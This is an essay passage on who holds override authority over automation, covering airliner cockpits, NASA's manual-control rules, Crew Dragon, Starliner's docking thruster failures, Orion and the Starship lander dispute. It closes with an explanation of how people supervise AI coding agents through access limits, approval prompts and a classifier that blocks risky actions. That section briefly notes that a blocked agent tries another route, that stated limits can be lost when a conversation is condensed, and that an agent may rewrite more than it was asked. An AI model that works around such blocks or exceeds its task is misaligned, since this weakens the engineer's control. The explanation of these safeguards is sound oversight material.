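An unconscious pilot cannot correct anything, so d is zero and an override has no value. A warning is useless too, so the system needs the power to take control. Hobbs and Li's 2023 count of 13 pilots saved is unusually good evidence, because in each case the aircraft was about to hit the ground.

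Airliner manufacturers still disagree about whether a computer should generally be able to overrule an alert pilot. Xu explains that an Airbus normally prevents its pilots from rolling past 67 degrees or raising the nose above 30 degrees, while a Boeing lets them exceed its limits in an emergency. Xu thinks both makers' aircraft crash too rarely for accident records to show which design is safer.

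### The failures that crews correct

A list of accidents makes people look worse at taking over than they are, because a fault that the crew handles may be recorded only in a maintenance log. The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them work out what to do, and they used the cut-out switches and landed safely at their destination.

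Observers on ordinary airline flights give some idea of how often crews make such corrections. A working group of the FAA and the airline industry reported in 2013 that crews had to manage an aircraft malfunction on about one normal flight in five. Since accidents are so rare, crews must succeed far more often than they fail.

The figure doesn't mean that pilots prevent a crash on one in every five flights, because many malfunctions are minor and a backup system would have dealt with others. Robert Nagel had tried to estimate what each X-15 malfunction would have led to without a pilot, but the airline figure includes no such estimate. Automation also makes corrections that nobody counts, such as when an autopilot steadies an aircraft in rough air. But the objection is a good one against anyone who cites Air France 447 or the 737 MAX to argue for removing the pilots, because in both cases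 the machine had failed first.

### Practice

The most obvious remedy is for pilots to fly by hand more often. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that the FAA advised airlines that year to let pilots do so whenever conditions permit, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. The FAA also advised airlines to train pilots for events such as losing reliable airspeed readings, but not to set a quota of hand-flying hours without scientific evidence for one.

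The evidence about which skills fade is mixed. Werfelman describes a study of 30 airline pilots who flew five basic manoeuvres in a simulator without their usual automatic aids. About three-quarters said they practised such skills often, but their average grades were well below the FAA's standard for airline pilots. A NASA study in 2014 found that pilots' hand control and instrument scanning stayed strong even when they seldom used them, but that mental skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, had declined.

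That distinction matters for training, because steering by hand along a route that a computer has drawn will do little for a pilot who has forgotten how to work out where the aircraft is. Xu reached a similar conclusion from surveys of more than 5,000 pilots, 105 incident reports and experiments in a Boeing 747 simulator. Pilots knew the basic operation of the automation but made most of their mistakes when they had to choose a procedure or reason about an unusual situation.

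Accidents blamed on poor manual flying are weaker evidence than they seem. Werfelman's examples include a helicopter that hit an unlit crane its pilot saw too late or not at all, and an Airbus that landed on the wrong runway. More manual flying practice might not have prevented either.

Simulators let people practise rare failures, but only ones that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted operators to be trained in general ways of finding a fault. She thought it odd to drill them in following instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions ran out. Soviet trainers, whose manual made repetition the main method, faced the same problem when the Soyuz 15 crew met a fault that was not on the trainers' list. The laboratory results also call for caution, because none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis had trained people by letting them experience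 a first failure of the automation.

### More time, and a smaller job to take over

An automated system that can predict when it will reach its limits can warn the person early. One driving-simulator experiment gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning before an automated car reached an obstacle. Drivers could take control within a couple of seconds in both cases, but with five seconds' warning they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. Having hands on the controls is therefore a poor measure of whether someone has really taken over.

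Early warning was not possible on Air France 447, because the autopilot lost its airspeed readings without notice. In such cases, it may help if the automation hands over only some of its tasks at first. A computer that can no longer follow a route might still hold the aircraft level while the pilots work out what has happened, provided enough sensors are working for it to do so safely. This would give the pilots the time that Bainbridge wanted operators to have.

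The division of work before the failure may also matter. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) argues that designers should consider how to split a task between person and machine, as well as how people move into and out of automation. It also warns that automation can harm performance if it doesn't reduce the person's workload. Bainbridge cites a case in which people still made every decision themselves, so checking the computer's advice only added to their work.

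Airlines have found it hard to turn this into fixed rules. Jamieson and Skraaning cite the FAA and industry working group's finding that several airlines first defined set levels of automation for pilots to move between. These airlines dropped the levels because pilots combine an autopilot, automatic throttle and other aids in ways that don't form a single scale. They now let pilots choose the combination that suits the situation.

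### Showing what the machine is doing

Displays can also show what the automation is doing and what it is about to do. Xu gives the mechanical example of a Boeing, where the control column and thrust levers move while the autopilot and automatic throttle are working, so a pilot can see or feel a change without reading anything. On an Airbus they stay still. Moving controls did not save the 737 MAX crews, despite seeming a clear advantage for Boeing. The crews could see the wheel that adjusted the tail turning beside them, but they still had to work out why.

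Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested displays of what automation was doing on licensed crews in three nuclear plant simulator experiments. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of controllers, safety interlocks and other small automatic devices, and the crews performed better. In the third, a computer took over whole procedures and displayed its activity on separate screens, but the crews did not perform better.

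The experiments don't isolate the cause, because the displays and the automation both changed. One plausible reason is that displaying a valve's position gives operators the information they need, whereas displaying the current step of a long procedure doesn't show them whether the procedure is the right one. The crews in the third experiment would have had to follow the computer's reasoning as well as its actions. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that people could do this only if the computer used methods they could follow and worked at a speed they could keep up with.

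## NASA's written rule on manual control (1998–2023)

The crews of Air France 447 and the second 737 MAX to crash had the authority to fly by hand, but it was little use to pilots who couldn't tell what was wrong or couldn't move the controls. NASA's written rules for spacecraft cover both that authority and some of what crews need to use it. The rules are part of human-rating, NASA's process for certifying that a space system is fit to carry people.

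The rule on manual control went through four versions in ten years. The table paraphrases the wordings in the 2011 slides, *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*. A margin here is the gap between what the vehicle can withstand or do and what the flight requires.

| Year | When the crew must be able to fly by hand |
|---|---|
| 1998 | In all phases of flight |
| 2003 | On ascent, wherever the vehicle's structural, thermal and performance margins allow |
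| 2005 | In all phases of flight, when a person can stay within those margins without killing or permanently disabling anyone on board |
| 2008 | Always, except during the climb through Earth's atmosphere if structural and thermal margins cancel out the benefit |

The slides fairly describe the rule for ascent as little changed, but for the rest of the flight the 2008 wording was stricter than the 2005 wording. In 2005 a designer could leave out manual control in any phase by showing that a person couldn't fly it safely. From 2008 that exception applied only to the climb through the atmosphere. NASA was loosening other human-rating rules at the time, and the number of technical requirements fell from about 59 in 2003 to about 32 in 2008.

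NASA (2023) then moved the technical requirements, unchanged, into a separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.29. Its experts had suggested many changes, but NASA postponed them to a later revision that would consider its Moon and Mars plans and its commercial partners. NASA's *8000* series of safety standards still lists the original version.

### Steering a rocket by hand

The Saturn rockets and the Space Shuttle let the crew steer by hand on the way to orbit, but no crew ever did. People have argued about whether the option is worth having.

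A rocket low in the atmosphere accelerates through thick air. If it points even slightly away from its direction of travel, the air presses on its side and can break it. The danger is greatest around max Q, when air pressure on the vehicle peaks. A flight rule barred Shuttle crews from steering by hand for the first 90 seconds of ascent. During most of the flight, crew members could take over by moving the stick, but during ascent they had to press a button first.

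Astronauts cannot feel how close the structure is to its limit, so they would have to follow steering directions on a display, which normally come from the automated guidance. NASA reasons that if the crew can only follow the guidance, they gain nothing by steering manually. The exception covers roughly the first 100,000 feet.

The best reason to want manual steering anyway is that the guidance might fail. But the crew would then need steering directions from another source, and one that accounted for the rocket's limits would amount to a second guidance system. Higher up, the thinner air is less likely to break the rocket, so a person has more room for error.

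Crews never used the override in flight, but this is weaker evidence against needing it than it seems. Saturn rockets and Shuttles carried crews on about 150 launches. Even if crews had needed to steer by hand on one launch in 50, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing no such case. Still, low in the atmosphere the override probably does more expected harm than good, because the crew would have little chance of correcting an error in time (d) and a mistaken takeover could destroy the vehicle (L2).

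### What the crew must be able to do

Clause 4.4.1 of the 2023 standard requires that the crew be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft wherever the mission depends on crew control, or where it would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. The clause doesn't require a separate control for every part. For example, an astronaut probably couldn't work each of an engine's propellant valves individually, but could use a throttle that moves them together.

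Clause 4.4.2 requires that the crew be able to override high-level automation, such as a change of mode or an automatic abort, when the switch to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe. Each programme decides how to apply this condition, together with NASA's Technical Authorities, specialists funded independently of the programme. They decide on the ground, with time to study the question, and the crew works within their decision.

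Clause 4.5.1 requires that the crew be able to control the craft's flight path and attitude by hand. A spacecraft might satisfy this clause and still fail 4.4.2 if it worked like the Airbus at Nagoya, whose pilot could move the controls but had not stopped the autopilot.

The explanation attached to 4.5.1 separates guidance from flight control, as the Shuttle's software did. The most robust kind of manual control uses an independent flight-control system that bypasses whatever has failed. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the guidance and command the normal flight-control system directly, along any path the craft can fly.

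Choosing among options that the automated guidance offers does not count as manual control. A screen that let an astronaut pick one of three landing sites would not satisfy the rule, even if all three sites were good. The exclusion is sensible because, if the guidance has miscalculated the craft's position, all three options may contain the same mistake.

Older spacecraft illustrate the difference. Mercury's mechanical linkage to a separate set of thrusters was close to the robust kind, while the Shuttle's commander had the minimum kind. On Apollo, adjusting the landing target in program P64 would probably not have been enough, because the computer still calculated the path. Program P66 comes much closer because the commander tilted the craft himself.

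The standard also requires manual control to be usable. According to a note to 4.5.1, nobody can fly safely or accurately by hand without instruments, displays, video or windows that show what the craft is doing, and these should be tested in a cockpit. Vasily Tsibliyev had two working hand controllers when he steered the Progress towards Mir, but no measurement of its distance or speed. When an uncrewed craft approaches a crewed one, as the Progress did, clause 4.6.1 requires that the crew be able to monitor its path and, at the least, order it to stop, continue or break away.

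Clause 4.5.2 requires that pilots give the craft's handling one of the best three grades on the ten-point Cooper–Harper scale, which rates how easily an aircraft or spacecraft responds to its pilot. This applies only when no failure has degraded the flight controls. If the guidance fails and the flight controls still work, the crew should have a craft that handles well. If the flight controls are the problem, as on the second 737 MAX, the standard allows worse handling. This exception is hard to avoid, but it means crews may get the worst handling when they most need to take over.

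None of these clauses requires the crew to practise, although NASA's separate standard on health and human factors includes crew training among its human-rating requirements.

### Aborts that start by themselves

The same standard requires the spacecraft to monitor its rocket during launch and to start an abort automatically, without human approval, when it detects that a catastrophic failure is about to happen, because there may be no time for a person to respond. On Gemini, an astronaut had to pull a ring to start an abort.

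The crew and the ground controllers must also be able to start an abort, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system. If safety officers on the ground send a command to destroy the rocket because it threatens the public, that command must automatically start an abort early enough to get the crew away. NASA cites two Soyuz crews who survived when their rockets failed because they had a robust abort system.

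Any one of these can start an abort without agreement from the others. This makes a missed abort less likely but a needless one more likely. A needless abort ends the mission and puts the crew through a dangerous emergency escape and landing. The rule therefore needs some way to prevent a false alarm from aborting the flight of a healthy rocket.

That is why 4.4.2, the override clause, includes automatic aborts. This is easy to miss because the standard's note on preventing an automatic abort refers readers to 4.3.2, which deals with emergency equipment. The crew's power to prevent an abort can coexist with the computer's power to start one if the crew acts beforehand. Once the computer has detected a failure, it may act too fast for anyone to veto, but a crew that already distrusts a sensor could switch off the abort that depends on it, much as the crew of STS-51-F switched off their engines'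 automatic shutdown.

The calculation from that flight shows how sure the crew would need to be that a warning is false before switching off the abort. Suppose, as an invented example, that an abort has a 2% chance of killing the crew and that staying on an exploding rocket is certain to kill them. Counting only deaths, they should switch off the abort only if the chance that the warning is true is below 2%. An odd reading would rarely justify that much confidence, but a reading from a sensor the crew knows is broken might.

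### Features or reliability targets

The rule requires a specific feature, manual control, but some engineers have argued that human-rating should set reliability targets instead. NASA would state how much risk it accepts, and designers would choose how to meet that figure. This approach is attractive because, if a spacecraft were safer without hand controls, a rule requiring them would make the crew less safe.

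NASA's reply, according to the slides, is that nobody can validate the reliability analysis. For example, NASA's 1998 target was a more than 99% chance that every crew would return safely over the life of a whole programme. For a programme of 100 flights, the risk of losing a crew on each flight could be no more than about one in 10,000. Demonstrating that by flying, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 flights in a row without losing a crew.

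Engineers therefore have to calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts and assumptions about how the parts interact. The calculation leaves out failures that nobody has thought of, such as the moisture in Gordon Cooper's electronics. Conditions during a launch abort are also hard to estimate. Studies for the Orbital Space Plane, a crew vehicle that NASA planned but never flew, indicated that 99% was probably unachievable, and NASA dropped the figure in 2003.

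Clause 4.2.2 of the current standard requires a spacecraft to meet numerical safety criteria with a stated degree of certainty, but it treats meeting them as only part of the case that the craft is safe. NASA's argument justifies having some protection that doesn't depend on the calculation being right. It doesn't show that manual control is the best such protection, because the crew's chance of saving the craft is just as hard to measure for failures that nobody has foreseen.

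### When more protection makes things worse

The critics also argue that every prescribed backup is one more thing that can fail or confuse someone. The 2003 rules required that no two human errors could kill or permanently disable anyone, and the astronauts' own Crew Office raised an objection that is some of the best support for the critics' argument. It said similar protections on the International Space Station had been "over-bearing" and had done little for safety. Guarding against so many kinds of error, it said, had made systems more complicated and prone to other errors.

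In 2005 NASA narrowed the rule to require that a craft survive two inadvertent actions, such as pressing the wrong switch. In 2008 it lowered the requirement to a minimum of one, which the 2023 standard keeps. The 2023 standard covers mistakes by ground controllers as well as the crew, and the craft must survive one even when something else has already failed.

The rule on equipment failures changed in a similar way. In 2003 and 2005 a spacecraft had to survive any two failures, but since 2008 the minimum has been one, or more where a safety analysis shows that more are needed. Past launches had shown that one backup could make a rocket much more reliable, but a second added very little.

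Shared faults are a likely reason. Suppose that a set of flight electronics fails on its own once in 100 flights, and that a fault disabling every set at once occurs once in 1,000. A spacecraft with one set would lose its electronics on about 11 flights in 1,000, compared with about 1.1 with two sets and 1.0 with three. The third set adds weight and wiring but prevents almost no further failures, because the shared fault disables it too.

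Weight was a serious problem for Constellation, NASA's programme to return to the Moon with a rocket called Ares and a capsule called Orion. Under a strict reading of the 2005 rule, Orion's designers gave systems three or four parallel sets of equipment, which added weight to a capsule that was already too heavy. After 2008 they started with protection against one failure and added more where the mission needed it. The most critical systems, including the flight electronics, ended up with protection against two failures.

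NASA also stopped requiring independently written backup flight software like the Shuttle's, which ran on a fifth computer. The Ares team concluded that its rocket didn't need any because the flight was short and the code simple enough to make the risk acceptable. The Orion team decided that its capsule needed a backup, which was meant only to get the crew through a crisis while the main software recovered. The team also planned manual controls that would let the crew breathe, communicate and manage essential power without a computer.

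NASA thus conceded much of the critics' case about redundancy while keeping its rule on manual control. These positions are compatible because a third copy of the same computer repeats the errors of the other two, while a person looking out of a window may not. This argument is strongest for the robust kind of manual control, because the minimum kind allows the crew's commands to pass through the normal flight-control software, in which case taking over gives no protection against an error in that software.

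*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) contains NASA's parallel rules for deep-space craft such as lunar landers. The rules repeat the clauses on overrides and manual control, but the exception for ascent through Earth's atmosphere appears only in a note. According to the document, restarting a computer after a shared software error may take longer than the crew has, and a dissimilar backup is preferable where practical.

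The rules are more flexible about failure tolerance. A designer can ask for an exemption by showing that a part is reliable enough, as long as the case rests substantially on test data. A long record of successful flights strengthens the case. Bayt offers no such exemption in the manual control clause. NASA's inspector general has questioned whether SpaceX's Starship lander will meet NASA's manual control requirement, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*.

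## Dragon, Starliner, Orion and Starship: how much manual control is enough (2018–2026)

NASA has already waived its manual control requirement for one crewed spacecraft, SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which has taken astronauts to the International Space Station since 2020. In March 2026, NASA's inspector general compared that decision with the plans for SpaceX's much larger Starship lander (report IG-26-004). According to SpacePolicyOnline, the inspector general noted that SpaceX had years of experience with a cargo version of Dragon before flying people on it, and that Starship will have no such record.

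### Crew Dragon: trusting a flight record

On a normal flight, Dragon's automation does all the steering from launch to splashdown. The capsule has no control stick, but astronauts can steer it from touchscreens. On the first crewed flight, in May 2020, Douglas Hurley flew it by hand twice as a test, the second time a little over 200 metres from the station, and then let the computer dock the capsule. The crew can also pull a handle to escape from a failing rocket, but they cannot steer the rocket.

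Every touchscreen command has to pass through software before a thruster fires, so taking over might not help if that software was at fault.

The cargo flights provided evidence about the automation's reliability. Cargo Dragons reached the station 20 times between May 2012 and March 2020, though a rocket failure destroyed another on the way up in 2015. If the craft had a 14% chance of failing on each visit, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be less than 5%. The record therefore makes a very unreliable craft unlikely, but a craft that failed once in 20 visits on average would still have a better than one-in-three chance of matching it. People also contributed to the record. In 2013, most of a cargo Dragon's thrusters did not start up after launch, and ground controllers got them working.

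The cargo craft's task was also easier. It stopped about ten metres from the station, and an astronaut inside the station caught it with a robotic arm, whereas Crew Dragon docks itself. An uncrewed Crew Dragon had docked only once before people flew in one.

In the expected-value comparison, a good flight record lowers p, the chance that the automation is wrong, but an override that is safe and easy to provide may still be worth having. Dragon's crew could still steer during an approach, when errors usually develop slowly and backing away is usually safe. That division of authority seems reasonable, given what NASA knew in 2020.

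Crew Dragon has since completed 12 crewed missions, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. These flights are a good reason to trust the automation but weak evidence on whether the waiver was justified, because nobody knows whether more extensive manual controls would have made any of them safer.

### Starliner: good controls, failing thrusters

Boeing's Starliner, which NASA funded alongside Crew Dragon, gives its crew much more control. Its first commander, Butch Wilmore, said after his flight that no other spacecraft could do as much (Fortune, 2025). He mentioned its easy switching between manual and automatic flight and a backup mode that connects the hand controllers directly to the thrusters. That backup mode sounds close to the most robust kind of manual control in NASA's standard.

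Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on 5 June 2024 and flew Starliner by hand for about two hours that day. Boeing's *Starliner Manual Piloting Demonstrations Successful* (2024) describes the tests. The crew used star trackers to work out which way the craft was pointing, in case all three flight computers stopped. They sped up and slowed down to show that they could break away from the station's orbit, and they turned the craft to the angle it would need for re-entry. In Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024), Wilmore said he was tempted to give the handling a one, the best possible grade, which he had never given as a test pilot.

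The next day, five of the small thrusters on the service module, the section behind the capsule, failed as Starliner approached the station. The sequence, pieced together from Wilmore's interviews and later reports, went roughly like this:

1. Two thrusters failed. The flight rules called for the crew to break off the approach, but NASA waived them, according to Jalopnik's *Astronauts Lost Control Of Boeing Starliner While Docking With International Space Station*.
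2. Two more failed. Starliner could no longer move forward, towards the station, and had less control over pitch and yaw. Wilmore was flying by hand and could still partly control it.
3. Houston told Wilmore "hands off". He let go of the controls, and the controllers reset the thruster system by radio, as R&D World reports. Two of the four thrusters came back.
4. A fifth thruster failed.
5. After a second reset, four of the five were working. Starliner returned to automatic mode and docked.

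Wilmore said he could give up control for the reset only because he trusted mission control completely, and he was very reluctant to hand over to the automatic system afterwards, according to Astrospace's *Il viaggio della Starliner verso la ISS è stato tutt'altro che sicuro* (2025).

Boeing had announced beforehand that Starliner's crew would fly by hand on docking day. The journalist Berger, who interviewed Wilmore in 2025, writes that Wilmore had to take manual control, so a planned test probably turned into an emergency. According to SpaceQ, NASA's investigators concluded that manual piloting "did not specifically contribute" to the failures. The craft's fault-detection software had shut the thrusters off.

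The most useful override that day therefore came from controllers on the ground, who restored thrusters that the automation had taken out of service. People had also overruled a protective system on the Shuttle flight STS-51-F, but that system was reacting to bad sensors. Resetting Starliner's thrusters was riskier because the thrusters themselves had a problem.

NASA published the 312-page investigation report in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) says the report endorsed the decision to dock, because backing away for another attempt or returning to Earth at once could have made the thruster problems worse. Stopping usually has a small expected loss, but here the crew needed the failing thrusters to stop and retreat as well as to dock. A flight rule that tells the crew to retreat therefore depends on the equipment they would need to do so.

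NASA then had to decide whether Wilmore and Williams should come home in Starliner. Technical teams told the investigators they had too little time to evaluate the data and work out explanations. Some people felt they had to prove the craft unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. In September 2024 NASA brought Starliner back empty. On the way down a thruster on the crew capsule failed too, which left only one for that direction of movement. The investigators wrote that losing it too would have meant losing a crew. The capsule landed safely, so Wilmore and Williams would have survived the return, but with no margin for another failure. They came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

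There were three root causes, none of them related to the controls. First, NASA had taken a "hands-off approach" early in the programme and learned too little about the craft. Second, Boeing's systems engineering had allowed the thrusters to operate outside their qualified range. Third, the programme had accepted more risk because it wanted two working suppliers. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier, uncrewed flights, so in this case there was a flight record that warned of the problem. NASA accepted the risk without fixing the overheating.

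### Orion: finding out how it handles

Wilmore based his high opinion of Starliner's handling on flying it in space. Astronauts could not judge Orion, NASA's own capsule for Moon missions, in the same way until April 2026, when Artemis II took four of them around the Moon. Orion automates its large engine burns, but NASA wants crews to be able to fly it by hand close to another spacecraft.

The first test began about three hours after launch on 1 April and lasted about 70 minutes. The crew used the rocket's spent upper stage as a stand-in for a craft they might dock with. Under NASA's plan, Orion would turn itself around and stop about 300 feet from the stage. The crew would then take over, make very small movements to check how Orion responded, and fly slowly to about 30 feet, using a docking camera to aim at a two-foot target. After testing fine control there, they would back away, follow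 the stage as it turned, and repeat the approach to a second target on its side. Orion would then leave automatically. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* reports that the crew completed the demonstration.

Orion's docking demonstration was meant to show how the real craft differed from the simulator, and Victor Glover noticed a difference almost immediately after taking the controls. He compared the ride to a rocky road, "but much quieter than in the sim". He called the craft "very precise", with quick responses in pitch and yaw, but said that roll was "very, very slow", according to Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026). A pilot who knows this can start a roll earlier. In 1982, Jack Lousma had no such warning that the Shuttle's speedbrakes would behave differently from those in his simulator.

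On 4 April Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen took turns flying for 41 minutes. They tried two thruster modes, one controlling all six directions of movement and rotation and the other only three (NASA, *Artemis II Flight Day 4*). Glover and the commander, Reid Wiseman, were to repeat the exercise on 8 April, but flight controllers dropped it. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 8* (2026) doesn't give a reason.

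CBS News' *Artemis II astronauts head for home, wrapping up final tests and experiments* reports that NASA wanted to see how precisely pilots and non-pilots could steer, because it is considering opening the commander and pilot positions to more astronauts. Boris Chertok had argued in the 1960s that a good engineer could control a spacecraft as well as a pilot could. Koch, an engineer, and Hansen, a former fighter pilot, took turns steering for 41 minutes, but that comparison is too small to settle much. The cancelled session would have helped to answer the question.

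Orion also worked properly throughout the tests, which showed that people could steer it in sunlight, near a target they were not docking with, when they had planned to take over. The tests give little evidence about d, the chance that a crew would notice a fault and correct it in time, except that they remove one reason it might be low.

### Starship: the dispute before the design review

NASA has hired SpaceX and Blue Origin to build separate landers. NASA's manual control rule would let the crew override the automated systems during descent. According to passages of IG-26-004 quoted by ArcaMax, SpaceX and NASA disagree about whether Starship meets "the intent" of that rule. The passages also describe manual control as part of "an essential crew survival strategy".

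According to the inspector general, SpaceX does not reject the rule. *NASA and SpaceX remain at odds over Starship's manual lunar landing controls* (2026) quotes the inspector general's report on the company's "stated acknowledgment and commitment" to meeting it. But the report also says that NASA's own tracking of the risk showed a "worsening trend". The word "intent" suggests that SpaceX is offering the crew some control and that NASA doubts it is enough. Letting the crew choose among the computer's landing sites, for example, would not meet the rule.

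The two sides need to agree by the critical design review, when engineers settle a design before they build it. The inspector general warned that if they don't, automation may become the only way to land, or SpaceX may have to make late and disruptive changes. Either outcome would make SpaceX more tempted to request a waiver to stay on schedule. A delay is a poor reason to grant one, because it makes manual controls more expensive to add but is not evidence that the automation is more reliable.

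SpaceX does have evidence of its own. Its Falcon 9 boosters have landed themselves hundreds of times. On 14 November 2026 it caught a Starship upper stage returning from orbit for the first time, between two mechanical arms on its launch tower. The day before, the guidance system had detected that the booster was out of position for a catch and diverted it towards the Gulf of Mexico, Greenwood reports in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (2026). A computer's ability to detect a bad approach reduces the need for a person to do it.

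These landings differ from a lunar one in important ways, though. SpaceX knows exactly where its towers and landing pads are, and they are clear of obstacles. A booster without a crew can also ditch in the sea if it can't land as planned. On the Moon, the computer will have to find a safe spot near the south pole, where slopes reach 20 degrees, but NASA requires the lander to tolerate only 8. Starship will stand 171 feet tall, compared with 23 for Apollo's lander, and the inspector general warned that its momentum could tip it over after touchdown.

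Both companies are to land on the Moon without a crew before they carry one. A single success would be weak evidence, as Buran's was. Starship's test will also differ from a crewed landing because the craft need not carry its life-support system or elevator, so it will weigh less than the crewed lander and need less thrust to land.

NASA's threshold for the risk of losing a crew during lunar operations is about 1 in 40, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. Showing through flights alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is no higher than this would take 119 consecutive missions without losing a crew. NASA plans the first crewed landing for 2028, too soon to build such a record. Much of the case for the automation will therefore have to rest on simulations, component tests, and any protection the crew would still have if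 those proved wrong.

Starship's crew may be less able to provide that protection than an Apollo commander, who stood at a window close to the ground and could see boulders that the computer could not detect. Starship's elevator sits just below the crew compartment, about 115 feet up, so the crew will still be above that height when the legs touch down. On Apollo 11, dust began to hide the ground when the lander was below 100 feet. Starship's crew may therefore depend on cameras and instruments near the end of the descent, and if the automation uses the same ones, a fault could give both wrong data. People are also unlikely to judge an 8-degree slope by eye as well as a good sensor can.

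The crew could probably do more good higher up, by rejecting a bad landing area while there is still enough propellant to reach another. A screen offering other sites would provide some of this benefit, but if the guidance system's position estimate were wrong, the crew would need to steer to another site themselves. NASA is right to insist on that ability unless SpaceX can show that such an error is very unlikely or that a crew would make things worse by steering. The Starliner investigation is a good reason to put the burden of proof on SpaceX.

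NASA's Office of Inspector General also recommended that NASA review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the Moon landers, and NASA agreed. In May 2026, the office's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* still described the two sides as disagreeing.

As of March, Blue Origin had not made its "key decisions" on manual control. In October *NASA'S Human Landing System*, by Steve Creech, NASA's lander programme manager, listed the company's critical design review for the 2028 landing as a milestone. Adding hand controls should be much cheaper if Blue Origin makes those decisions before the review than after it. NASA intends to use whichever lander is ready first, which gives both Blue Origin and SpaceX a reason to avoid anything that would delay them.

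NASA will test Orion with both landers in Earth orbit in 2027, on Artemis III. In July 2026, NASA said that control would work differently with each. When Orion is docked with Blue Origin's lander, Orion's software will control both vehicles, and up to two astronauts will enter the lander, which will carry the main flight software and control systems of the lunar version. When Orion is docked with Starship, Starship's software will control both vehicles while the crew stays in Orion. At the time, NASA and SpaceX were still choosing which controllability tests to run. The flight may show how well Starship handles with a capsule attached, but it will not show whether a crew inside Starship could land it.

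### When help from Earth comes too late

Controllers in Houston could reset Starliner's thrusters because their commands arrived almost at once. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions. A crew that asks a question from Mars must wait at least 6 minutes for the answer, and sometimes about 45.

The first program alarm on Apollo 11 came just over five minutes into a descent of about 12 minutes, and Houston told the crew within half a minute that they could continue. On a Mars landing with the same timing, Houston's answer would have arrived about a minute before touchdown at the shortest communication delay, and more than half an hour after the crew had landed or died at the longest.

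A spacecraft near Mars therefore has to be autonomous, meaning able to operate without help from Earth. That leaves open whether a person or a machine on board should be in charge. The time available to respond is a reasonable guide, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued for industrial plants. A machine has to handle an engine fault during landing, while the crew can handle failures that allow a few minutes, if they have the right information. Controllers on Earth can keep authority over decisions that can wait for hours, such as whether to change the week's plan.

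Moving authority to the crew is of little use unless they also have the knowledge to use it. The spacecraft would need to carry the command to reset a thruster and some way of judging whether the thruster was safe to use again. On Apollo, hundreds of specialists helped with such judgements, and only the ground could detect a slowly drifting sensor. A crew of four can't replace all of them, so software would have to supply much of their expertise. The crew would then rely on one computer's diagnosis to decide whether to overrule another, so the two would need to be independent enough not to make the same mistake.

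On a Mars mission, controllers on Earth would also be less able to stop a crew from making a mistake. In 1973 Soviet controllers lost a space station because their order to switch off its thrusters came two minutes too late. Controllers would learn of a problem at Mars at least three minutes after it began, and their order would take at least three more minutes to arrive.

NASA is rehearsing some of this on the ground in a project called CHAPEA, in which four volunteers at a time live for 378 days in a simulated Mars habitat at Johnson Space Center, with delayed messages to and from the outside. The first crew finished in July 2024, and a second entered in October 2025. These simulations can show how a small group copes with equipment trouble and slow replies over many months. However, volunteers can leave in a real medical emergency, and they don't have to land a spacecraft while waiting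 for Houston to reply.

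## How people supervise AI agents (2023–2026)

A spacecraft's crew has only the overrides that its designers built in before launch, but someone using an AI agent can often change who approves its actions with a single keystroke, in the middle of a task. Five things determine how much authority that person has:

- access, meaning the files, accounts, websites and programs the agent can reach
- approval rules, which specify which actions must wait for permission and who gives it
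- interruption, the power to stop or redirect the agent while it works
- logging, which gives people a record to check afterwards
- reversibility, which depends on backups and version histories

Limits on access are the most dependable safeguard, because they work even when nobody is paying attention. An agent without the password to a customer database can't delete the database, however badly it misreads an instruction. But someone has to change the limits each time the agent needs new access, so people are tempted to set them too loosely.

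### One coding task

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its documentation from November 2026 shows how these powers work together. Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks the agent to fix a discount that the checkout miscalculates. The engineer can start in plan mode, where the agent reads the code and proposes a fix but normally can't edit it until the engineer accepts the plan.

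After that, the engineer can supervise the work in two main ways. In manual mode, the software shows an approval prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the riskier actions in the engineer's place.

| Step | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project's code | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
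| Edit the discount calculation | The engineer approves | Goes ahead |
| Run a new script to test the fix | The engineer approves | The classifier reviews it |
| Discard changes that nobody has saved to the version history | The engineer approves | The classifier blocks it by default |
| Upload the fix to the team's shared copy of the code | The engineer approves | The classifier normally allows it |
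| Put the new version on the live website | The engineer approves | The classifier blocks it by default |

The edit goes ahead in auto mode because it is easy to undo. The engineer can compare the old and new code in the version history and restore the old code if necessary. But if a bad update reached the live site, customers might pay the wrong price before anyone noticed.

The engineer can also set limits in ordinary language, such as "don't upload anything until I've looked at it". The classifier then blocks uploads until the engineer lifts the limit, even if the agent judges that the engineer has already looked. However, the software condenses long conversations, and the limit can be lost if this removes the message that stated it. A written deny rule is safer because the software stores it separately and applies it in every mode.

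When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually learns which rule it broke and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the engineer starts getting prompts again. If the classifier returns no verdict, the software denies the action. The engineer can review recently blocked actions and let the agent retry one. The software keeps a transcript of the session, and the classifier's default rules forbid the agent from altering it.

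Anthropic found in its research on coding agents that people decide what to build and the agent decides how. For example, an agent could correct a shop's discount by changing one line or by rewriting the whole pricing system, and an engineer who checked only the final price might not notice the difference.
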